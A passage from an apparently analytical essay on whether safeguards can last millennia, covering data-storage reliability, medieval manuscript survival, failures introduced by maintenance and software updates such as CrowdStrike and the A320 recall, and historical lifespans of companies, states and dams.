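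To check within a year whether a system meets the target, a buyer could fill a thousand identical systems with a petabyte each, an exabyte in all. If the systems only just met the target, about seven bits would flip. (Rosenthal says five, but his half-life implies seven.) The number could easily be a few higher or lower by chance, so the buyer would need more data or more time to get a reliable result. Even the one-year test would cost ten times as much as the system.

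The point about cost is weaker now. By the 3/t rule, storing an exabyte for a year without a single flip would be more than enough to support the target with 95% confidence. The cloud storage company Backblaze has drives that can hold nearly six exabytes, judging by the table in Doyle (2026), *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*. A large operator could therefore show that random flips are rare enough, if its system beat the target comfortably. Rosenthal's other objection still stands. Software bugs, operators' mistakes, fires and attacks also destroy data, often several copies at once, and a year of testing gives almost no evidence about events that happen once a century.

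Manufacturers' figures don't fill this gap. Sun Microsystems claimed that one of its storage systems would last 2.4 million years on average before losing data. Rosenthal points out that this average would be correct even if three systems in ten lost data in the first year, as long as the others lasted long enough. The figure also came from a model of how the parts behave, not from observing systems over such a period.

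Storage in large data centres has proved less reliable than specified. Studies published from 2007 found that operators replaced disks two to four times as often as the manufacturers' figures implied, although some of those replacements were due to faults elsewhere in the system. Another study followed 1.5 million drives in NetApp storage systems over 41 months and found more than 400,000 cases of silent corruption. Over 30,000 of these were discovered only while the system was using the corrupted data to rebuild a failed drive, when they could have caused permanent loss. The CERN measurements described earlier imply a half-life of at most 200 million years per bit, about four billion times too short for Rosenthal's target.

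Backblaze's drives failed at an annual rate of 1.73% between April and June 2026, according to Doyle, with 1,498 failures among about 354,000 drives. Backblaze (2026) reported a rate of 1.36% for the whole of 2025. Failure rates differed widely between models. Two 12-terabyte models from the same maker, both about seven years old on average, had rates of 1.1% and 7.6%. An archive that had bought only the second model would have had about seven times as many failures as one that had bought only the first, and all its copies would have shared the same weakness.

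Some models had no failures, but this is weak evidence of reliability. The largest such group, 1,079 drives, ran for 268 drive-years, so by the 3/t rule its true failure rate could be as high as 1.1% per year. The average age of the drives is no more than ten years for any model. Keeping an archive on disks for a century will therefore probably require moving the data to new drives at least ten times.

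### Separate custodians

In September 2025, South Korea lost almost as much data as Rosenthal's petabyte in a single fire. Burning batteries at a government data centre in Daejeon took down 96 systems, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception, G-Drive, held 858 terabytes of work files for 125,000 officials. In Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, an interior ministry official explained that this "large-capacity, low-performance storage" had no backup. One ministry had reportedly kept all its work there instead of on staff computers. Officials believed that final reports had survived in a separate document system.

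Data can be lost even when no equipment fails. Baker and colleagues describe a customer of the photo service Ofoto who lost all her pictures because she hadn't bought anything within the required period. The company had sent its warnings to an old email address. In another case, a company closed a research laboratory and sent its data on tape to another laboratory. By the time anyone wanted the data, nobody knew what was on which tape.

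They add that organisations usually cover up such losses, so other archives can't learn from them. They recommend a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe"), which Rosenthal helped to create at Stanford University, spreads the responsibility among many organisations. Each participating library keeps its own copies of journals on an inexpensive computer, and the computers audit one another. Each computer periodically requests a short digital fingerprint of a document from a random sample of the others. The request includes a new random number that changes the fingerprint, so a computer that has lost the document can't reuse an old answer. If nearly all the fingerprints differ from its own, the requesting computer replaces its copy with one from the publisher or another library. If the sample is closely split, it alerts a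 person, because random damage to a few copies should not produce such a split.

The libraries in LOCKSS have separate buildings, staff and budgets, so one fire or bankruptcy is unlikely to remove every copy. But they run the same software, and Baker and colleagues warn that attackers could use an audit process to spread damage. LOCKSS also needs enough libraries to keep taking part.

An extra copy with a separate custodian protects against accidents, but it also needs funding, which makes the archive more likely to run out of money. Keeping a petabyte on disk cost about $1 million a year in 2008, according to figures that Rosenthal cites. If the annual cost falls by 30% every year, the total over all future years is 1/0.3, or 3.3 times the first year's cost, so one payment of about $3.5 million would cover an extra copy forever. If the annual cost fell by only 10% a year, the total would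 be ten times the first year's cost. If it stopped falling, no fixed sum would be enough unless it earned interest.

### Media that need no upkeep

A more durable medium would let an archive survive periods when nobody pays for it. Microsoft's Project Silica stores data inside glass. Extremely short laser pulses change the glass at millions of tiny points, and a microscope reads the changes. Dumé (2026) reports in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* that a plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick can hold 4.8 terabytes. A petabyte would fit on 209 plates, a stack about 42 cm high.

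Microsoft's researchers estimate that the data would remain readable for 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature. They repeatedly heated written plates to 500 °C to speed up ageing, and followed the changes with an optical method that doesn't damage the glass. To extrapolate from hot tests to cooler storage, engineers usually use the Arrhenius equation, in which the time a change takes is

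t = A exp(E / kT)

T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A is a constant for the material. E, the activation energy, is the energy barrier that atoms must cross for the change to happen. Testers measure t at several high temperatures, work out A and E, and calculate t for a lower temperature.

A small error in E causes a large error in the calculated lifetime. In an invented example, data last ten hours at 500 °C and E is 2.86 electronvolts. The equation then gives a lifetime of about 10,000 years at 290 °C, but only about 2,000 years if E is really 10% lower. At 20 °C the calculated lifetime is over 10²⁷ years. This figure resembles the tiny probabilities Ord and colleagues criticised, because something the test did not include would destroy the data long before then.

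Testing at high temperature can also miss the process that limits how long data lasts at room temperature. A hypothetical second kind of decay, with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, might ruin the data after a century at 20 °C. Heat speeds this decay up much less than the first, so at 500 °C it would take 23 days. If the first process destroys the data in ten hours, testers may never see the second. Richard Black, who led Project Silica, acknowledges that the 10,000-year figure leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion.

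Earlier claims about durable media justify some caution. Baker and colleagues report that manufacturers sold CD-ROMs as lasting decades or even a century, but that many were unreadable after two to five years. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from a magazine's tests and an online news item, but it concerns discs that people had actually stored.

Glass has several competitors:

- **DNA.** In 2015, researchers in Zurich sealed DNA in tiny glass beads and heated it. They estimated that its data would last about 2,000 years in a central European climate and more than two million years at −18 °C.
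- **Film.** Makers of polyester microfilm commonly claim about 500 years.
- **Metal.** The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, expects its engraved nickel disc to last for thousands of years. It holds only about 13,000 pages, but anyone with a good microscope can read them.
- **Ceramic.** *Universal Numerical Simulation Model for Laser Material Processing* (2025) describes a project that uses lasers to engrave data in an extremely thin ceramic layer on glass. The best laser settings are still unknown.

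None of these estimates is based on observing the medium for anything close to the claimed period. There is much better evidence for the durability of parchment and clay tablets, although they store far less information.

*Project Silica*, a presentation to the US Library of Congress (Black 2026), lists freedom from copying and auditing as an advantage of glass. That freedom is useful during a war or a funding crisis, but an archive that never audits its plates gives up most of the benefit of having two copies. Suppose accidents make each plate unreadable once in 10,000 years on average. An unchecked pair would last 15,000 years on average. If someone checked the pair once a century and replaced any bad plate, the average would be about a million years, provided that the accidents were independent. An unchecked second plate would also give little protection against ageing, since both plates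 would wear out at about the same time. Durable media and regular audits therefore work best together, because custodians can neglect a durable medium for generations.

Glass storage isn't on sale yet. Microsoft finished its research in 2025, and Black considers the laser the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

### Keeping the bits readable

In 1986 the BBC celebrated the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, a survey of England, by recording life in modern Britain on laser discs. About fifteen years later, the parchment of 1086 was still legible, but few working disc players remained, and researchers had to imitate the original computer in software to recover the BBC's material.

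Baker and colleagues treat an obsolete format as another latent fault. It affects every copy equally, so extra copies don't help. Camera makers' "RAW" formats, for example, are often secret, and photographers can lose their pictures if a company stops supporting its format. Encrypted data are even more vulnerable, because losing the key makes every copy useless. An archive can check its formats from time to time and convert files while the old software still works, but this requires a custodian, and each conversion may lose some information.

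The BBC recovery used emulation, in which a program makes a new computer behave like an old one so it can run the original software. This leaves the files unchanged. But the emulator runs on a particular kind of computer, so someone has to keep rewriting it or run old emulators inside newer ones. Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed designing an imaginary computer so simple that future programmers could recreate it from a short description. Archivists would store each file with a decoding program for that computer.

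His proposal combines emulation with self-describing records, which contain an explanation of their own format. That explanation is also written in some language or format, which may itself need explaining, so the final explanation must be in a form people can already read. For about 1,400 years, nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, although thousands of inscriptions had survived. The Rosetta Stone made it possible to decipher them because it carried the same decree in hieroglyphs and in Greek, which scholars could still read. Planners of nuclear waste repositories face the same problem when they design warnings for the distant future.

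Durable media can make data harder to interpret. In the cheaper borosilicate version of Project Silica, neighbouring marks blur together, and Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* explains that a machine-learning model must separate them. Someone who found a plate in 10,000 years would need a suitable microscope, a way to reproduce the model, and knowledge of the error-correcting code and file formats. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* (2026) proposes writing QR codes in glass that can be scanned directly. This removes some of the difficulty, but the finder would still have to know how QR codes work.

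### Copying by hand

Medieval literature shows how well a chain of custodians preserved information over centuries. Before printing, a story survived only if people kept copying it or looked after existing copies. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many heroic and chivalric tales in six European languages have been lost, and reports 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts.

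They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many works survive in only one manuscript, and few in exactly two, there are probably many more that survive in none. The minimum number of lost works is about

f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of works known from one manuscript and f₂ the number known from two. With 326 and 143, the formula gives 372 lost works. About 68% of the works therefore survive, with a 95% range of 63 to 74%. A related calculation puts the survival of manuscripts at 9%. Both are upper estimates, because the method finds only the minimum loss. Survival varied widely between languages, from 39% of works in English to 81% in Irish.

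Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that this method treats manuscripts of very different ages alike. They instead simulated scribes copying manuscripts for 250 years and accidents destroying them for 500. They estimate that up to 60% of French chivalric tales and 99% of their manuscripts have disappeared, compared with Kestemont and colleagues' figures of 46% and 95% for French. An earlier simulation, *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (2022), found that only 22% of Old French epics survived. The studies disagree most about the rarest works, which left the least evidence.

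If the average manuscript is 600 years old, 9% survival means a loss rate of about 0.4% per year. With 1% survival over 500 years, the rate is about 0.9%. Either way, a medieval manuscript was less likely to disappear in a given year than one of Backblaze's hard drives is to fail. The works did better than the manuscripts, with an annual loss rate of about 0.06% on Kestemont and colleagues' figures. At that rate, only about 0.2% of them would remain after 10,000 years. That is probably too pessimistic for the surviving works, since libraries now protect them and printers and archivists have made many more copies.

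Copying protected the works less than the number of manuscripts suggests. The works originally averaged about 35 manuscripts each. If every work had had 35, and each manuscript had an independent 9% chance of surviving, 96% of the works would still exist. But popular stories had hundreds of copies and others had only a few. Kestemont and colleagues found that Irish and Icelandic copies were spread more evenly across works than French ones, which helps explain why fewer Irish and Icelandic works were lost.

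Disasters such as library fires caused some of the losses, but many manuscripts disappeared because their owners no longer valued them. Parchment was strong, so people cut it up to strengthen the spines of new books, make small boxes or wrap meat. One surviving fragment of an Old Norse collection had been used to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

A work can survive only in inaccurate copies. Scribes made mistakes and sometimes changed a story to suit their readers, and later scribes copied the changes. Scholars try to recover the original by working out which manuscripts descend from which and comparing the branches, a form of error correction by majority vote. But in 70 to 83% of the family trees they have reconstructed, only two branches descend from the earliest recoverable version, so there is no majority when the two disagree.

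## Failures caused by repair, inspection and updates

If nobody services a safeguard, latent faults accumulate until an emergency exposes them, but each service may leave the safeguard worse than before.

### How often to repair

Suppose latent faults appear in a safeguard at a rate λ, and emergencies arrive at a rate d. Engineers service it every T years and repair whatever is broken. A latent fault then lasts T/2 on average, so the safeguard is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. Each service also has a probability h of causing a disaster by itself, for example because a technician starts a fire. The yearly risk of disaster is then about

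h/T + dλT/2

Rarer services make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2h / dλ)

In the table, a latent fault appears once in 50 years on average, an emergency comes once a century, and one service in 10,000 causes a disaster. The best interval is then one year. (The table uses an exact calculation, because the formula overstates the risk at long intervals.)

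| Time between services | Disaster caused by a service, within 1,000 years | Disaster caused by a latent fault, within 1,000 years | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 70% | 0.8% | 70% |
| One year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 18% |
| Ten years | 1.0% | 60% | 60% |
| A century | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Never serviced | 0% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Even the best schedule leaves an 18% chance of disaster. Better workmanship reduces h, but the lowest achievable risk falls only in proportion to the square root of h. A 99% chance of getting through the 1,000 years would require h to fall 400-fold, to one in four million, with a service every 18 days. By the 3/t rule, showing that technicians were this careful would take 12 million services without a disaster.

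Servicing a safeguard can also introduce a new latent fault. If this happens in one service in a hundred, and the next service always finds the fault, the safeguard is out of action an extra 1% of the time, no matter how often it is serviced. With yearly services, these faults raise the chance of disaster from 18% to 26%.

### Servicing aircraft

During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington did operational research for the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command. His group studied two squadrons of B-24 Liberators that hunted submarines from Ballykelly in Northern Ireland. According to the American pilots' association AOPA, only about 20 of the squadrons' roughly 40 aircraft were ready to fly at any time.

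Waddington's group plotted unplanned repairs against the time since each aircraft's last scheduled service. Ignizio's *The Waddington Effect, C4U Compliance and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* shows that repairs rose after a service, then settled at about six per ten hours. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". INFICON's *The Waddington Effect on Wafer Fabs* adds his observation that breakdowns showed no sign of rising again after 40 to 50 flying hours, when the next service was due. This is good evidence that the services were too frequent, but it doesn't show how long the aircraft could have gone without one.

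A recent study found a weaker effect in general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. According to AIN (2026), the study compared accidents from 2008 to 2024 caused by the aircraft alone with those caused by human error alone. The risk from the aircraft was 33.8% above normal in the first hour after an inspection and stayed above normal for at least 31 hours. Even if it had stayed 33.8% higher for all 31 hours, the extra risk would equal only the normal aircraft risk from about ten hours of flying, so an inspection that prevents more than that is still worthwhile.

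*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), by Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines, sorted aircraft components by how their failure rates changed with age. Only about 11% had failures related to age, according to Fabrico's *The Six Failure Patterns*. For 68%, the failure rate was highest just after installation and then dropped to a nearly steady level. These results challenged the airlines' earlier assumption that most parts wear out and that replacing them at a fixed age would prevent failures. The well-known "bathtub curve", with high failure rates at both ends of a part's life, is uncommon (Zabawski, 2018, *Failure probability curves*).

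Replacing a working part restarts the early period in which failure is most likely. Suppose a new part has a 2% chance of failing soon after installation and then fails at a rate of 0.1% per year. If engineers replace it only when it breaks, there will be about one failure in 1,000 years. If they replace it every five years, there will be about five failures in the same period, about four of them soon after installation.

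These findings cover decades of service and could mislead over longer periods. *US Navy analysis of submarine maintenance data* also found no relationship between age and reliability for most components. But it counted a component as wearing out only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points per year, enough to go from 10% to 20% in 33 years. A component whose rate rose a tenth as fast would not have counted, yet its yearly failure rate would go from 10% to 40% in 1,000 years.

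### Faulty software fixes

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM concluded that once a software product had been in use for long enough, users would usually do better to install fixes only for problems they had already met. He used records of faults in the company's large software products. As mentioned earlier, about a third of these faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running, and more than a quarter would each appear only once in about 1,600 years. Most of the benefit of fixing faults came from correcting a few frequent ones early on.

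If a software fault causes a failure about once in 5,000 years, someone who uses the program for ten years has only a 0.2% chance of encountering that failure. Fixing the fault might do more harm than leaving it in place. In 2011 Zuoning Yin and colleagues examined fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux, and found that 15% to 24% of the sampled fixes were wrong. If 15% of fixes each introduced a fault that caused a failure once in 50 years, fixing the 5,000-year fault would make the expected failure rate 15 times higher.

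AI can write fixes much faster, but many of its patches have had similar problems. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches by AI coding agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and manual checks found that about 29% of those, or roughly one in twelve of all passing patches, were certainly wrong. The rate of faulty fixes should fall, because the models of 2026 are much stronger and a machine-checked proof can show that a patched program still meets its specification.

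Adams's advice is less suitable for a safeguard that has to last. A fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average has an 18% chance of causing one within 1,000 years, and a program with a hundred such faults would fail every 50 years on average. If the first failure would be permanent, the safeguard's owners also can't wait for a fault to cause a failure before fixing it.

### Eastern Air Lines flight 855

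On 5 May 1983 a Lockheed L-1011 with 172 people on board left Miami for Nassau and lost all three engines. NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traced the failures to a routine check the night before. Two mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in each engine's oil system. The plug collects metal particles, which warn of engine wear. All three new plugs lacked the rubber seals needed to stop oil from leaking past them.

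The mechanics normally took plugs with the seals already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them collected three plugs from the stockroom. The plugs came in sealed bags tagged as serviceable, and neither mechanic checked for seals. The mechanics then turned each engine for about ten seconds to look for leaks, but later tests showed that a leak took about twenty seconds to appear.

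When the gauges showed no oil in any engine, the captain assumed the instruments were wrong, because he put the odds of losing all the oil at "one in millions". The crew had shut down one of the three engines at the first warning. After the other two failed, the crew restarted it about 4,000 feet above the sea, and nobody was hurt.

Eastern had changed more than 100,000 plugs in the previous year and a half and had recorded 12 earlier incidents of oil loss from these plugs or their seals, or about one per 8,000 changes. If the mistakes had been independent, all three engines would have been affected about once in 600 billion services, but this happened after about 33,000 services.

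The airline had also begun checking the plugs more often. In 1981, after several engine failures, the manufacturer recommended an inspection about every 25 flight hours, and Eastern cut its interval from about 90 hours to 22. More frequent checks gave earlier warning of engine wear, but also gave mechanics about four times as many chances to make a mistake. Of four airlines compared, only Eastern required new seals at every check. The others replaced them only when necessary, and two of them had never had to shut down an engine because of a plug.

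The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) criticised the FAA for treating the earlier incidents as isolated. Eastern had also treated them as isolated, usually disciplining or retraining the mechanic. After the accident, the airline packaged the seals separately and required a leak test of at least 30 seconds.

### The missing door bolts

The door plug on an Alaska Airlines jet blew out in January 2024 because Boeing's workers had removed all four of its bolts during a repair in the factory, and nobody put them back. Even one bolt could have prevented the blowout (Michigan Public, 2025), so having four gave good protection against metal failure, but not against a repair that removed them all.

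Boeing's procedures allowed only specialists to open or close a door plug, and none was working when somebody closed the one that blew out. Nobody had properly recorded the job, so inspectors didn't know there was anything to check, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Installing the bolts and checking that they were there therefore depended on the same paperwork.

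### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike makes security software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to companies that run essential services.

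The fault had been present since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules could refer to 21 items, but the program supplied only 20. In the company's tests, and in the first rules it released, the 21st item was matched by a wildcard that accepted anything, so the program never had to read it. One of the July rules required a specific value for that item, which made the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A separate checking program had approved the rule because it was written as if the program supplied 21 items.

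CrowdStrike trusted the new release partly because four earlier ones had worked without trouble. None of those had used the 21st item, so they provided no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its main program in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules to everyone at once, including customers who had stayed behind, so that the software could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules file after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers could not start up to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, the number of computers online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

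### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down, slightly injuring 22 people. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between the two computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

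Airbus found that A320 flight-control computers running a software version called L104 were vulnerable to solar radiation. In the worst case, the elevators could move enough to overstress the aircraft. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so Airbus told airlines to return both computers on each aircraft to the previous version before the next flight, which would take about three working hours (*Removal of ELAC B L104*, 2025). Reuters reported that about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half of the worldwide fleet (*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). Four days later, fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to CAPA's *Airbus* (2025).

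The L104 update was meant to make the aircraft safer. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed it among the upgrades that keep flight protections working after a failure. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how such an update could make a computer vulnerable to radiation. A particle can flip a bit inside a processor, where error-correcting memory gives no protection. Designers therefore have several channels repeat each calculation, or they keep three copies of critical data. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without these precautions, but calls this a guess.

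The American investigation was still open in May 2026. In July the European regulator's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026) still described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The directive kept the ban on L104 but allowed other replacements besides the previous version.

### Repairs from Earth

A bad update can permanently disable a spacecraft because nobody can reach it to undo the change. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for more than six years, controllers sent it new instructions for charging its ageing batteries. The instructions overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth, and it never made contact again.

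Mars Global Surveyor was lost in 2006, after ten years in space. Controllers had tried to correct a mismatch between its two computers and written the correction to the wrong place in memory. Five months later, this caused a solar panel to jam against its stop. The spacecraft then turned so that sunlight overheated a battery, and the spacecraft probably lost power within twelve hours. The same mistake had misdirected its main antenna, so it could not report the problem.

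Without updates, however, Voyager 1 would have been useless by 2023. The probe left Earth in 1977, and in November 2023 it began sending unreadable data because a memory chip had failed. No other part of the memory had room for all the lost code, so engineers split the code up, stored the pieces in several places and altered the program to find them. By April 2024 they could read the probe's engineering data again, although each command took more than 22 hours to arrive.

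Voyager 2 was luckier than Viking when a mistaken command turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth in July 2023. Controllers restored contact about two weeks later with an unusually powerful signal. If that had failed, the probe was still due to realign itself in October, as it was programmed to do several times a year.

### Reducing the harm from repairs

Installing an update on a few machines first limits the damage if the update is faulty. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rules to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for its rules, but computers outside the first group now wait longer for protection against a new attack.

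Staging updates works much less well against slow faults. Suppose a civilisation has five copies of a safeguard and updates one per year. By the time it updates the last, the first four have run the new version for a total of ten years. A fault that appears on average once in ten years of running has a 63% chance of appearing by then, but one that appears once in 1,000 years has only a 1% chance. A fault triggered only by a particular date or a rare emergency could still strike all five copies together after the last update.

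Rollback (returning to an earlier version) worked for the A320 because the old software was still available and mechanics could reach the computers. It was much harder for CrowdStrike's customers because the update had disabled the machines that needed to receive the correction. A remote safeguard therefore needs a recovery system that updates can't alter. Voyager 2's automatic realignment was effectively such a system. Plans to reset AI systems to earlier versions need the same protection. Rollback can also restore old faults, and it doesn't undo damage that has already happened.

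Using different crews for redundant equipment makes it less likely that one person's mistake will affect every unit. Records of shared failures at reactors also include such mistakes. American rules for airliners on long flights over water restrict work on similar critical systems during the same visit, and usually require different technicians when such work can't be avoided. Two mechanics worked on Eastern's aircraft, but both made the same assumption about parts from the same stockroom. Servicing one engine per night would have protected the aircraft better, because the first engine would have lost its oil within about an hour of running, while the other two still had theirs.

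A design that needs no maintenance avoids these mistakes, which is one attraction of passive barriers for nuclear waste. But it has to be extremely durable. In the example with one emergency per century, an unserviced safeguard would need a latent fault rate of about one per 90,000 years, 1,800 times lower than the rate in the table, to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 years. If someone later discovered a flaw in the design, having no way to repair it would be a serious weakness.

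Inspecting a safeguard without disturbing it is often a better compromise. Nowlan and Heap favoured checking parts for early signs of failure and replacing only those that showed such signs. Sensors and optical tests can make these checks frequent without anyone opening the equipment. These checks still miss faults that give no warning, so someone has to run the safeguard to find out whether it works.

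## How long institutions and built structures have lasted

Somebody has to organise repairs, audits and updates, so a long-lived safeguard usually depends on a long-lived institution. Researchers have measured how long companies, states and constitutions last, mostly with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that doctors also use to study how long patients live.

### How to read a survival curve

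A survival curve shows what fraction of a group survives to each age. The main difficulty in drawing one is that records often end while some members are still alive or operating. If a study of companies ends in 2009, a firm that started in 2000 and is still trading has lasted at least nine years, but its full lifetime is unknown. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving out censored cases makes lifetimes look too short, because the longest-lived members are the most likely to outlast the study.

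The Kaplan–Meier estimator solves this by counting each member for as long as researchers could observe it. If N members are under observation at a given age and D of them end at that age, a fraction 1 − D/N survive it. The chance of reaching any later age is the product of these fractions:

S(t) = (1 − D₁/N₁) × (1 − D₂/N₂) × (1 − D₃/N₃) × …

Suppose 100 firms start together, 10 close in the first year, and the records of another 30 then stop. If 6 of the remaining 60 close in the second year, the estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The 30 firms count toward the first-year survival rate but not the second-year rate.

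A constant failure rate gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line bends downwards if risk rises with age, as it does for adult humans, and flattens out if risk falls with age, as it does for fish, most of which die very young. The best estimate of a constant rate is the number of failures divided by the total years lived by all members, including the censored ones.

### Companies, states and constitutions

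Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Among firms that both started and ended in that period, half disappeared within about seven years. Including firms whose start or end fell outside the period raised this to between 10 and 12 years. Apart from a safer first few years, the failure rate hardly depended on a company's age. Assuming a constant rate, they estimated it at 5.8% per year. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 companies in Britain survived for 70 years after 1948, which implies a failure rate of about 6.3% per year.

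Daepp and colleagues treated a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Of these deaths, 45% were mergers or takeovers and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. Counting only the bankruptcies and liquidations would lower the death rate to about 0.5% per year, although the database lists the reason for another 28% of deaths only as "other".

Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that 41 ancient empires had lasted about 220 years on average, and that their risk of ending had stayed roughly constant as they aged. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and their lifetimes also fitted a constant risk. The test of fit was lenient, however, because Ciliberti took the average lifetime from the same data.

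*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries or so, then levelled off. The pattern appeared in two databases, of 324 and 291 states, according to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). It remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. States lasted about 200 years on average, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), so their average failure rate was about 0.5% per year. The rate must have been higher than that for old states, since it was lower for young ones.

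Part of the rise may come from how states were chosen. The larger database includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on a ruler's charisma (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). Some empires fall apart when their founder dies, so this rule probably removes early failures and makes young states look safer than they were. Short-lived states also leave fewer records, which would affect both databases.

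Only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. If the risk of a constitution ending were constant, that would be about 3.6% per year. An extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives somewhat lower annual risks, which peak at 2.7% at age 15 and fall to about 2% by age 50. At those rates, about 60% of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years, so the two sets of figures don't quite match, but both imply a risk of a few per cent per year.

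The last column of the table compares each rate with one in a million per year, the rate needed for a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

| Group | Failure rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Multiple of the required rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British companies (Cambridge Judge Business School) | 6.3% | 0.2% | 63,000 |
| North American listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | 5.8% | 0.3% | 58,000 |
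| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | 3.6% | 2.6% | 36,000 |
| Premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | 0.5% on average | over 60% | 5,000 |
| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 0.45% | 63% | 4,500 |
| Empires of all periods (Ciliberti) | 0.34% | 71% | 3,400 |

To have even a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, an institution would need a failure rate almost fifty times lower than the lowest in the table.

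### When an institution stays the same

All these rates depend on what researchers count as an ending. In Kemp's database, Rome's change from republic to empire can count as the end of one state and the start of another. Ciliberti's data combine the Roman and Byzantine empires but separate every Chinese dynasty. If imperial China counted as one state, it would have lasted more than 2,100 years. The choice of cases also matters, most of all for the longest lifetimes. Two of Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires, Elam and Venice, are among the 30 that Kemp excluded because their dates or status as states were too uncertain.

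The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years, but its rules and some of its teaching have changed greatly. Cardinals have controlled the election of popes only since the 11th century, popes ruled much of central Italy until the 19th, and in 1965 the Church endorsed a right to religious freedom that earlier popes had condemned. Oxford has taught students for more than 900 years, but it reserved most senior posts for Anglicans until 1871 and did not give degrees to women until 1920.

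Norway's constitution of 1814 is one of only 14 national constitutions, out of about 900, to have reached the age of 100, according to The Local. Many of the others were adopted less than 100 years ago. The Local also reports that the constitutional scholars Tom Ginsburg and James Melton attribute the Norwegian constitution's long life to how easily it can be amended. In 1851, for example, parliament lifted the original ban on Jews entering the country.

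The Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi traced its founding to AD 578. It went into liquidation in 2006, when a larger construction company bought its assets. Its carpenters still build temples under the old name, so the company lasted 1,428 years if the change of owner counts as its end, and more than 1,440 if it doesn't.

These cases are good evidence that an institution can keep its name, and often its general purpose, for many centuries. They are much weaker evidence that its values or rules can stay fixed (lock-in), because several survived by changing their rules. A safeguard that must enforce the same ban for 10,000 years needs stability of a kind that neither Oxford nor Norway's constitution has shown.

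### Dams and irrigation works

Large dams have a much better record than institutions. Engineers commonly put their historical failure rate at around one in 10,000 per year, about a thirtieth of the rate for empires. At that rate, a dam would have a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 years. A 99% chance of lasting that long would require a failure rate a hundred times lower.

A dam's failure rate depends strongly on its age. The International Commission on Large Dams reported in 1995 that about 70% of failures happened within ten years of a dam's completion. Filling the reservoir tests the foundations for the first time, so many design mistakes show up early. A dam that has passed this test is safer than average for a while, but most large dams were built after 1950, so nobody has measured how often they fail when they are 500 years old.

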